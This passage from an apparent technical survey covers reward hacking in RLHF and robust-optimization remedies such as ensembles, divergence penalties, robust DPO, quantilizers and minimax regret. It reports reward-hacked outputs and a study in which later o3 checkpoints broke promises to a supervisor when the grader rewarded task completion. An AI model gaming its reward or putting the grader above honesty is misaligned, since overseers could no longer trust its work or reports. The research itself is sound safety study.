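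A simpler method, *best-of-$n$*, leaves the language model unchanged. It draws $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. The distribution of returned answers has a divergence from the reference model of at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 3.6 for 100 answers and 10 for 60,000.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Suppose that the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model adds an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. The best-scoring of 100 answers then has an average score of 3.55 and an average true reward of 1.77. Half of the score is error, as Smith and Winkler's shrinkage formula implies. The average true reward still rises with more answers, reaching about 2.7 for the best-scoring of 10,000, so errors of this kind make optimization less useful but never harmful.

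Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that optimizing against a learned reward model becomes harmful when taken too far. Human judgments are too expensive to collect for every policy, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimized against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This decline is called *overoptimization*, a form of reward hacking.

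With $d$ for the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

$$d\,(a-b\,d)\;\;\text{for best-of-}n,\qquad d\,(a-b\ln d)\;\;\text{for reinforcement learning},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and is back at its starting value at four times the peak's divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

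They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better among the recorded comparisons, for example, a reward model may give high scores to answers that are far too long. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A penalty on divergence didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked only like stopping the training earlier. (They warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.)

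How far to optimize therefore depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In their theory, comparisons give no information about answers that people didn't compare. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, so no policy can do better than the best relevant answer among those. With $p=1$, the limit is $3.8\,\sigma$ for 600 comparisons and $5.2\,\sigma$ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%.

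Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. With error-free labels, growth in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to $\ln M$ fitted about equally well, so the results support sharply diminishing returns more strongly than the exact formula. Under their rule, the divergence should grow no faster than $\ln M$, so ten times as many comparisons allow at most 2.3 more units of divergence, or about ten times as many answers in best-of-$n$.

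### An effective reward for uncertain scores

A developer who stops early treats all high scores with the same suspicion. A pessimistic developer instead lowers the scores that are most uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for this from distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Let $p$ be a distribution of plausible rewards for one answer. The *effective reward* is the worst average reward under any other distribution $q$, with a penalty for moving away from $p$:

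$$\tilde r=\min_q\,\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_q\,r+\beta\,D(q,p)\bigr\}.$$

To solve this, let $C=\mathbb{E}_p\,e^{-r/\beta}$ and define $q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, which shifts probability toward low rewards. Writing out the divergences shows that, for every $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q\,r+\beta\,D(q,p)=\beta\,D(q,q^*)-\beta\ln C.$$

A divergence is never negative, and $D(q,q^*)$ is zero when $q=q^*$. The minimum is therefore

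$$\tilde r=-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_p\,e^{-r/\beta}.$$

This is the insurer's entropic risk from the section on sampling, with rewards in place of losses. It allows any distribution but applies a penalty that grows with distance from the nominal distribution, whereas the DRO section used a ball of fixed radius.

Suppose that an answer's reward is equally likely to be 1 or 3. With $\beta=1$, the effective reward is

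$$-\ln\frac{e^{-1}+e^{-3}}{2}\approx1.57,$$

which lies between the minimum of 1 and the mean of 2. The worst distribution gives the lower reward a probability of 88%.

| $\beta$ | Effective reward | Mean minus variance$/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.17 | 0.00 |

The formula connects three rules that developers already used. As $\beta$ grows, moving away from $p$ becomes too expensive and the effective reward approaches the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, all the probability moves to the lowest plausible reward, which gives the worst-case rule. In between, expanding the logarithm for large $\beta$ gives

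$$\tilde r\approx\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are now the mean and variance of the plausible rewards. This variance-penalized rule is exact if $p$ is normal. In other cases it can be far too cautious when $\beta$ is small. In the last row of the table, it gives a value of 0 to an answer worth at least 1.

The choice of $\beta$ can change which answer ranks higher. An answer whose reward is known to be 1.7 ranks below the uncertain one if $\beta=10$ but above it if $\beta=1$. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ here as in the policy's penalty, which leaves developers one fewer setting to tune, but a developer could choose the two separately.

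The paper presents no experiments, and the formula doesn't establish that pessimism is right. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper gives $\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_p\,e^{r/\beta}$, which raises the value of the uncertain answer to 2.43. The distribution $p$ also has to be estimated. If it is estimated from five reward models with normally distributed scores, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. Using the exact formula on so few scores makes the effective reward too high on average, the same optimism that Sadana and colleagues found for insurance premiums.

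### Averaging several reward models

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models trained separately for the same task. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three rules on ensembles of five. The models shared training data but had different random seeds, which changed their initial output layers and the order of the data. A larger reward model again served as the gold standard. Because human raters often disagree, Coste and colleagues also ran a version with a quarter of the labels wrong.

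In best-of-$n$ with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% when labels were correct and about 75% when they were wrong. The worst-case and variance-penalized rules showed no overoptimization, but averaging did when labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small divergence penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers. The ensemble therefore prevented overoptimization with less loss of quality, but it required training and running several reward models. Adding members beyond four or five helped little.

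These labels came from a model, and the errors added to them were random. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less favorable conclusion. For each task and model size, they fine-tuned five separately pretrained networks five times each, producing 25 reward models. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the three tasks, pairs of models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

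Averaging the scores of reward models with different pretraining worked best. In a summarization task, summaries selected this way beat the reference model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. Taking the minimum score generally did worse than the other rules, though cautious rules did slightly better than the mean for small reward models. The most effective ensemble also took the most compute, since it required five pretraining runs.

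Even this ensemble didn't prevent reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against it, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. In one summarization task, the summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. All the members of the ensemble gave these outputs high scores, so neither averaging the scores nor taking the minimum could help.

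To see the effect of shared errors, suppose each reward model's error is the sum of a part common to all the models and a part of its own. Both parts, like the true rewards, have a standard deviation of 1.

| Scores used to pick the best of 100 answers | Average true reward of the pick |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.45 |
| Mean of five | 1.69 |
| Mean of unlimited reward models | 1.77 |
| The true rewards | 2.51 |

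Five members provide most of the benefit of an ensemble. The remaining loss comes from the error the members share, which their disagreement doesn't measure. Adding members shrinks the uncertainty calculated from their disagreement toward zero, but the error of their mean never falls below 1. The safety margins in the section on uncertainty sets failed for the same reason when errors had a common cause.

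Some ensembles save computation by having their members share even more. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three small output layers on a single network and reports about the same gold score as with three full reward models, after one pass through the data instead of three. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other such designs, which add small trainable modules to a shared network or average the parameters of several reward models. However, Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that models with a common origin are more likely to make the same mistakes.

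### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

An alternative measures how much an answer differs from typical ones, even if every reward model scores it highly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-$n$. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers from the language model. Its predictions are less accurate for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from the score. Training the network requires prompts but no new human judgments.

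They tested the method on questions with known answers. The small network learned only from grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), so the other two tests, harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), were new to it. Each cell shows the highest accuracy reached with up to 512 answers, then the accuracy with all 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
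|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Adding the penalty raised the peak and reduced the later decline on all three tests. Ignoring the reward model worked even better on the two harder tests. Pessimism can limit the harm from a bad reward model, but it doesn't make the model's scores informative.

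The extra computation is modest. Each answer needs two more network passes, which take about as much computation as the scoring and can run in parallel with it. The penalty has to be strong. On GSM8K, final accuracy was 72.5% when the penalty had a weight of 20% and 81.0% when it had a weight of 80%. A more accurate predictor was worse at detecting unusual answers, because it predicted their features well too.

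The method also rejects good answers that are unusual. This matters little for school mathematics, where a typical answer is often correct, but it could matter a lot when the request is for an original idea. An answer can also be familiar or unfamiliar for superficial reasons. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the penalty moved a wrong answer from first place to 996th out of 1,000, probably because it lacked the required format. Some of the gain may therefore come from better formatting.

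Yu and colleagues make a similar complaint about an earlier method, which keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the reference model. It rarely beats ordinary best-of-$n$ at the best value of $n$, although it improves steadily as $n$ grows and doesn't require the developer to know that best value.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, change the reward model as well. Theirs compresses each answer into a short vector $s$, and training rewards it for keeping information that predicts human preferences and discarding the rest. They then subtract a multiple of the *Mahalanobis distance*,

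$$\sqrt{(s-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the vectors for the reference model's answers. The distance counts a deviation as large if the reference model's answers rarely vary in that direction. Answers at the same distance lie on an ellipsoid, as in the uncertainty sets of that name. Miao and colleagues prove that the penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism in the space of these vectors.

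Across four language models and 15 data sets, reward-hacked answers were consistently outliers by this measure, while other answers from the trained policies were not. But GPT-4 labeled answers as hacked or normal by looking for common patterns, so it would have labeled a new kind of hack as normal.

GPT-4 also judged the quality of the answers. The table compares a policy trained with the compressed reward model, but without the distance penalty, against policies trained in other ways. All the policies are versions of Llama2-7B. The remaining comparisons were ties.

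| Opponent trained with | Helpfulness: won, lost | Harmlessness: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 58.5%, 13.9% | 63.6%, 7.6% |
| Standard reward model and divergence penalty | 64.4%, 9.9% | 34.9%, 28.4% |
| Ensemble, mean | 49.2%, 15.3% | 54.3%, 11.8% |
| Ensemble, worst case | 44.0%, 17.7% | 49.1%, 16.3% |

The first two rows show that the effect of a divergence penalty depends on the task. With the penalty, the standard policy did worse in the comparisons on helpfulness but much better on harmlessness. With another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, the standard policy with this penalty even beat the compressed reward model on harmlessness, by 37.8% to 29.7%. Adding the distance penalty reversed that result, and Miao and colleagues' method won by 33.9% to 27.1%.

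The distance penalty had a smaller effect on helpfulness. On Llama2-7B, the policy trained with it won 28.2% of comparisons against the same policy without it and lost 24.2%, so most of the improvement came from the reward model. It is also unclear which ensemble rule is best, since the worst-case rule was harder to beat on Llama2-7B but the mean was harder to beat on Mistral-7B.

### Robust forms of direct preference optimization

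*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model. Since the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, its probabilities reveal the rewards up to a constant: $r(y)=\beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))+\text{constant}$. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula lets developers train the policy directly on comparisons. If people preferred $y$ to $y'$, the loss is

$$\ln(1+e^{-m}),\qquad m=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_0(y')}.$$

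*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods without a separate reward model also overoptimize, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits the resulting decline well. The study used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward.

Robust versions of DPO differ in which part of the data they allow to be wrong. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) protects against a shift to any prompt distribution within a given total variation distance of the training data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reviews earlier methods, including one that optimizes for the worst weighting of several groups' preferences and another that assumes a known fraction of the labels is wrong.

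*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards only against errors in the preferences. Developers control how they collect prompts and answers, so more data reduces uncertainty about them, but human preferences remain noisy no matter how many people record them. *TPO* (2026) guards against errors in the preferences, the prompts and the group weights, and uses a Wasserstein set for the preferences.

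The effect on a single comparison is easy to derive. The ordinary loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, so one recorded choice pushes the policy toward ever more extreme probabilities. Now suppose that the label could be wrong with a probability of up to $\varepsilon$. If $m$ is positive, the worst case is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1+e^{-m})+\varepsilon\ln(1+e^{m})=\ln(1+e^{-m})+\varepsilon m,$$

so robustness adds a penalty proportional to the margin. *TPO* derives a one-sided penalty of this form. The best margin is now finite, at $\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, this is 2.2, and training on this comparison stops once the odds of the preferred answer against the other are nine times what they were under the reference model.

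This protection also reduces the influence of correct labels. If the true error rate is 1%, the best margin would be 4.6, and the robust policy learns less than it could from an obvious choice. Protection against a change in prompts has a different drawback, because it gives extra weight to the prompts with the highest loss. These may be prompts that the policy handles badly or prompts on which people's recorded choices are mostly noise.

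None of these sets directly addresses answers that nobody compared. Reweighting prompts or changing labels doesn't add such answers to the data, just as a divergence ball around the farmer's record doesn't add kinds of years that the record lacks.

### What disagreement misses

Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble is useful evidence that a score may be wrong. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with correct labels, disagreement nearly tripled while the policy trained on the average score, as would happen if training found answers that only some of the models overrated. It rose only slightly with the variance penalty. But low disagreement is weak evidence that a score is right. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers that are hard to rank, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in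 the same wrong direction.

Measures of unfamiliarity can catch some of these shared errors, but the chatbot's lists show their limit. About one answer in 12 in the preference data was a list, so no single list looks unusual. What changed was how often the policy wrote them. If the reference model writes lists 8% of the time, raising their share to 50% requires a divergence of only

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.08}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.92}\approx0.61.$$

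Picking the best of four answers already produces a divergence of up to 0.64. A limit strict enough to prevent the lists would therefore also rule out most useful optimization.

New human comparisons of the policy's current answers can reveal an error that the reward models share, because they don't depend on the models' scores. Gao and colleagues estimate that if training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and the reward model is retrained on such comparisons for each round, the final true reward rises by $b\,d\ln k$. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round requires a new set of human judgments, which correct only the errors that raters notice. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Further comparisons by the same raters, from the same camera angle,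 would have rewarded the same trick. More comparisons also can't supply a goal that the raters' judgments leave out.

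## Protection when the objective itself may be wrong

If an AI system's objective leaves out something that people value, its designer may not know that anything needs correcting. The designer might try to protect against the omission as if it were a parameter error in a linear program. This would mean defining a set of plausible objectives and giving up a little of the stated one, hoping for a system that does acceptably well whichever objective is right.

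This argument has four premises. The set must contain the true objective. Optimizing must not create errors that weren't there when the designer chose the set. Good plans that are safe under every objective in the set must lie near the nominal optimum, or the sacrifice won't be modest. The designer must be able to measure the sacrifice to judge whether it is worth making. For the bus depots, all four premises were reasonable. The planner could bound the energy use of a trip, and a trip doesn't use more energy because a schedule relies on it.

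### A goal that the objective leaves out

Suppose that a system divides 10 units of a resource among five goods, and that the true value of a plan is the sum of the logarithms of the five amounts. The best plan gives each good 2 units, for a value of $5\ln 2\approx3.47$. But the designer forgets the fifth good and states the objective as

$$w_1\ln x_1+w_2\ln x_2+w_3\ln x_3+w_4\ln x_4,$$

with every weight estimated at 1. The nominal solution gives 2.5 units to each of the four named goods and nothing to the fifth, so the true value is minus infinity.

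If the designer protects against errors of up to 50% in each weight, the worst weight for a good is 0.5 when the logarithm of its quantity is positive and 1.5 when it is negative. The guaranteed value is therefore a strictly concave function that treats the four goods alike, so its maximum is again at 2.5 units each. Protection halves the reported value, from 3.67 to 1.83, without changing the plan. Protecting against errors of up to 90% would give the same plan, because the fifth good has zero weight in every objective in the set.

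Most of the loss in true value comes late in the optimization. Cutting the fifth good from 0.1 units to 0.001 raises the stated objective by 0.04 but lowers the true value by 4.6.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and a robot's objective includes only some of them. Optimizing any fixed objective of this kind eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The five goods satisfy both conditions if the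 attributes are the logarithms of the amounts, since no logarithm can exceed $\ln 10$ but each can fall without limit.

The result depends on these conditions. If the value of each good were the square root of its amount, leaving out the fifth good would reduce the total from 7.07 to 6.32, a loss of only 11%.

A more careful designer might have remembered the fifth good, but *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that it is routinely impossible to specify a reward perfectly, for much the same reasons that legal contracts are incomplete. Anticipating everything takes too much effort, and engineers can't turn every goal into a reward that a system can learn from.

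### Covering what the designer might have meant

A designer who suspects that the fifth good matters can protect it without knowing its weight. If that weight could be anything from 0 to 1, the robust plan gives the fifth good 1 unit and the others 2.25 each. This plan's true value is 3.24, close to the best attainable 3.47. Robust optimization works well here once the uncertainty set includes the missing good.

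*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to look for gaps in a stated reward automatically. The method treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. Designers write a reward with certain training environments in mind, so rewards that lead to the same behavior in those environments are about equally likely to be what the designer meant. In the paper's example, a robot crosses grass and dirt to reach a target, and the reward doesn't mention lava because the training maps have none. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behavior in training, so the plausible rewards include some that penalize it heavily. The robot samples from these rewards and picks the path whose worst result across the sampled rewards is best.

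On test maps with 5% lava, this robot entered the lava substantially less often than one that took the reward literally, even though it had no lava sensor, only 50 raw measurements for each square. This is good evidence that a set of plausible rewards can cover a goal the designer forgot, provided the measurements reflect it. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into the known terrains. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target, and the cautious one because it had to infer the plausible rewards from terrain that was already classified.

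The method assumes that the plausible rewards include a reasonable approximation to the true one. Its drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

Worst-case planning over rewards also needs a reference point, because the zero of a reward scale is usually arbitrary. In the plan above, the fifth good gets 1 unit only because $\ln 1=0$. If the designer measured the goods in half-units, the fifth good would get half as much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, including the robot's initial state. The typical features of the training environment worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to that environment.

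### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

The set can also be defined by limiting the error in the reward for each state. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue against this because a *proxy*, a reward that stands in for the true one, can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, average speed is the proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated in ordinary driving, but training a policy to maximize speed can break that correlation. Laidlaw et al. therefore assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ over the states and actions of a trusted *base policy*.

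Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy for the worst reward that satisfies this assumption. Their formula for the worst case has a short derivation. Scale the proxy $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Then

$$R=r\tilde R+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is uncorrelated with $\tilde R$. Let $L$ be the frequency of a state and action under the new policy, divided by its frequency under the base policy. Under the base policy, $L$ has mean 1, and its variance is the $\chi^2$-divergence between the two policies. If the new policy has an average proxy reward of $g$, then $L-1=g\tilde R+e$, where $e$ is uncorrelated with $\tilde R$ and has variance $\chi^2-g^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst $Z$ is the one that points directly against $e$, so the new policy's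 average true reward is at least

$$r g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

With $r=0.8$ and $g=1$, this guarantee is 0.8 if the divergence is 1, but −0.4 if the divergence is 5. A policy that changes its behavior more than the proxy reward requires can lose the whole guarantee.

This kind of set can protect goals that nobody has specified. If the base policy always gives the fifth good a reasonable amount, a plan that gives it nothing has infinite divergence from the base policy.

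Liu and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks, including traffic control, pandemic policy and training a language model. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which penalizes the divergence without using this exact worst case. This was expected, since they were trained to maximize worst-case reward. On the true reward, which is a more informative test, the new policies were only competitive. One version of the method assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing in training, the same problem as with the fifth good.

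The set places no limits on rewards in states that the base policy never visits, so the guarantee covers only policies that avoid them. Liu and colleagues estimate $L$ with a neural network, but on two tasks the network detected no unvisited states, possibly because it can't recognize rare ones. The correlation is also unknown in practice, and they chose a value for it by comparing worst-case returns, which contain no information about the true reward.

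### Errors that training creates

The coefficients of PILOT4 stay the same whatever plan the solver chooses. A reward function is also fixed while a policy trains against it, so training can expose errors in the function but can't add any. This is the strongest argument for assuming that optimization creates no new errors, but training also changes the policy, which may come to depend on the grading process instead of on what the designer wanted.

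In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how far versions of OpenAI's language model o3 follow the grader rather than the developers. The versions were saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a policy that follows either one behaves the same way. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. Each copy then received a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

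| Version of the model | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the version from late in training also followed the grader's preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, more than the early version did. This was true whether the opposing preference came from users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. Little changed when the grader wasn't one of the two sides, so it is unlikely that the later versions simply absorbed the documents better.

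The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two, and the honesty experiments compared only an early and a late version. Even so, the results are direct evidence against the premise, because further training made the model's honesty depend more on what the grader rewards, and a set of reward functions chosen in advance doesn't describe that change. Højmark and colleagues point out that varying the training tasks may not help, because following the grader earns a high reward on all of them. Training for the worst reward in a set would still use a grader, so it offers no obvious protection either.

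### When safe plans are far from the optimum

Protecting the bus schedules caused little loss in quality because many alternative schedules were nearly as good. This may also hold for an AI system that has many acceptable ways to do a task. But two similar objectives can have very different best policies.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a goal worth $M$ but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. The true reward comes only from the goal, but the proxy reward also includes a small amount for each step in an intermediate state that is useful only as a means to the goal. Suppose this amount is $M/20$ and the agent can reach the goal once every 100 steps. Under the proxy, pursuing the goal yields about $M/100$ per step, while staying in the intermediate state yields $M/20$. The best policy for the proxy therefore never reaches the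 goal, and its true reward is zero.

The error is only 5% of the largest reward. A designer can protect against it by allowing for the possibility that the means is worth nothing. This gives the right policy, but that policy earns about 80% less proxy reward.

Staying close to a trusted policy doesn't always keep the risk small either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for *heavy-tailed* reward errors, whose extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution. Suppose the error in an answer's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, for any $t$ above 1. A policy that raises the share of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases its average reward by about 15, at a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.15. A second policy, which raises the share of errors above 100,000 to 0.01%, gets the same increase at a divergence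 of 0.0024. With normal errors of the same standard deviation, that increase would require a divergence of 150. The second policy behaves like the trusted one 99.99% of the time, so it can have a huge reported reward and be no more useful.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the divergence penalty eventually makes the true value as high as desired if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. The two reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13, and it would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues expect real errors to depend on the true value.

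El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error's distribution determines whether further optimization of a measure is useless or harmful. The relationship between the error and the goal also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which large errors come with low true values, and there a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster. The five goods have a similar relationship, because taking units from the fifth raises the stated objective.

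### Sampling from a trusted distribution

A *quantilizer* ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by the stated objective and samples from the top share $q$, rather than looking for the best action, to avoid the extremes. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with a system that has to make money on the stock market and might cause a crash because its objective doesn't count the damage.

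Sampling from the top share $q$ multiplies the probability of any action by at most $1/q$. If the trusted distribution causes a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with $q=1\%$ causes one at most one time in 10,000. The same bound limits heavy-tailed errors. If an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer raises that to at most one in 10 million.

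*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose observed reward is wrong in a few states. Suppose 10,000 states have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 100 of them are worth nothing and appear to be worth 1. An agent that maximizes the observed reward ends up in one of the 100. An agent that chooses at random among all states with an observed reward of at least 0.9 gets an average true reward of about 0.86. But it must first visit every state, which could itself be dangerous.

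Quantilizers rely on the trusted distribution being mostly harmless, and they rarely choose excellent but very unusual actions. Their protection also weakens over a sequence of choices. An agent that samples from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a harmful sequence up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution.

### When the cautious choice is to do nothing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that switching the robot off at once is the best worst-case choice in their model. If the designer knows only that the robot will improve the stated objective, then in the worst case the robot gains almost nothing on a named attribute and destroys a large amount of an omitted one. They get better results by assuming that the robot wastes no resources and that a person updates the objective often enough. Alternatively, the robot can keep every omitted attribute constant,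 though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when nobody has a list of those attributes.

The choice of criterion also affects how often caution leads to inaction. *Minimax regret*, an alternative to worst-case value, picks the decision whose largest regret across all plausible objectives is smallest. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes its use when a person's utility function is only partly known. The table compares the two criteria when either of two objectives may be right.

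| Plan | Value under objective A | Value under objective B | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Moderate | 6 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Bold | 10 | −8 | −8 | 8 |

Doing nothing has the best worst-case value, because the moderate plan could lose 1. But doing nothing could also forgo a gain of 10, so the moderate plan is the best choice by minimax regret. Regret also doesn't depend on where each objective's zero is set. Adding 5 to every value under objective B leaves the regrets unchanged, but it makes the moderate plan the best choice by worst-case value too.

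Minimax regret also has drawbacks. Adding a reckless plan worth 20 under A and −30 under B changes the choice from moderate to bold, even though the rule rejects the reckless plan. A large possible gain can also justify a large risk. If both active plans were worth −1,000 under B, the rule would favor doing nothing, but it would no longer do so if the bold plan were also worth 2,000 under A. Minimax regret also doesn't help with an omitted goal, because giving units to the fifth good only adds regret under every objective that ignores that good.

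*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies the minimax regret criterion to sequences of decisions with uncertain rewards. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020), Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes solve such problems exactly if the uncertainties are independent, but have to balance accuracy against computation time if they are linked.

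The criterion may also help when a policy learns the wrong goal in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies policies whose learned goal matches the intended one in most training situations but not after deployment. If only 1% of the training situations distinguish the two goals, a policy with the wrong goal loses at most 1% of the average reward, but its regret in those situations can equal all the reward available there. The paper proves that such policies can be nearly optimal for expected value but not for minimax regret. In simple simulated worlds, training methods based on regret were more robust, though they didn't always find a policy with minimal regret. These methods also need a correct reward to calculate regret.

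### Asking a mentor

A cautious agent can also ask for help instead of doing nothing. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that assigns probabilities to possible models of the world and its rewards, and updates them as it learns. The agent takes the most probable models that together cover a share $\beta$ of the total probability, and follows the policy with the best worst-case result across them. If that result is zero, or if a mentor seems likely to do much better, the mentor chooses the action.

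Their main safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened, provided that a computer can recognize it within the limits set for the agent's models. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w},$$

where $w$ is the initial probability of the true model. The proof uses a second model that is identical to the true one except that all rewards are zero after the event, and $c_E$ is the ratio of their initial probabilities. Both models predict the data equally well until the event happens. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent therefore always considers the second model, and causing the event looks worthless.

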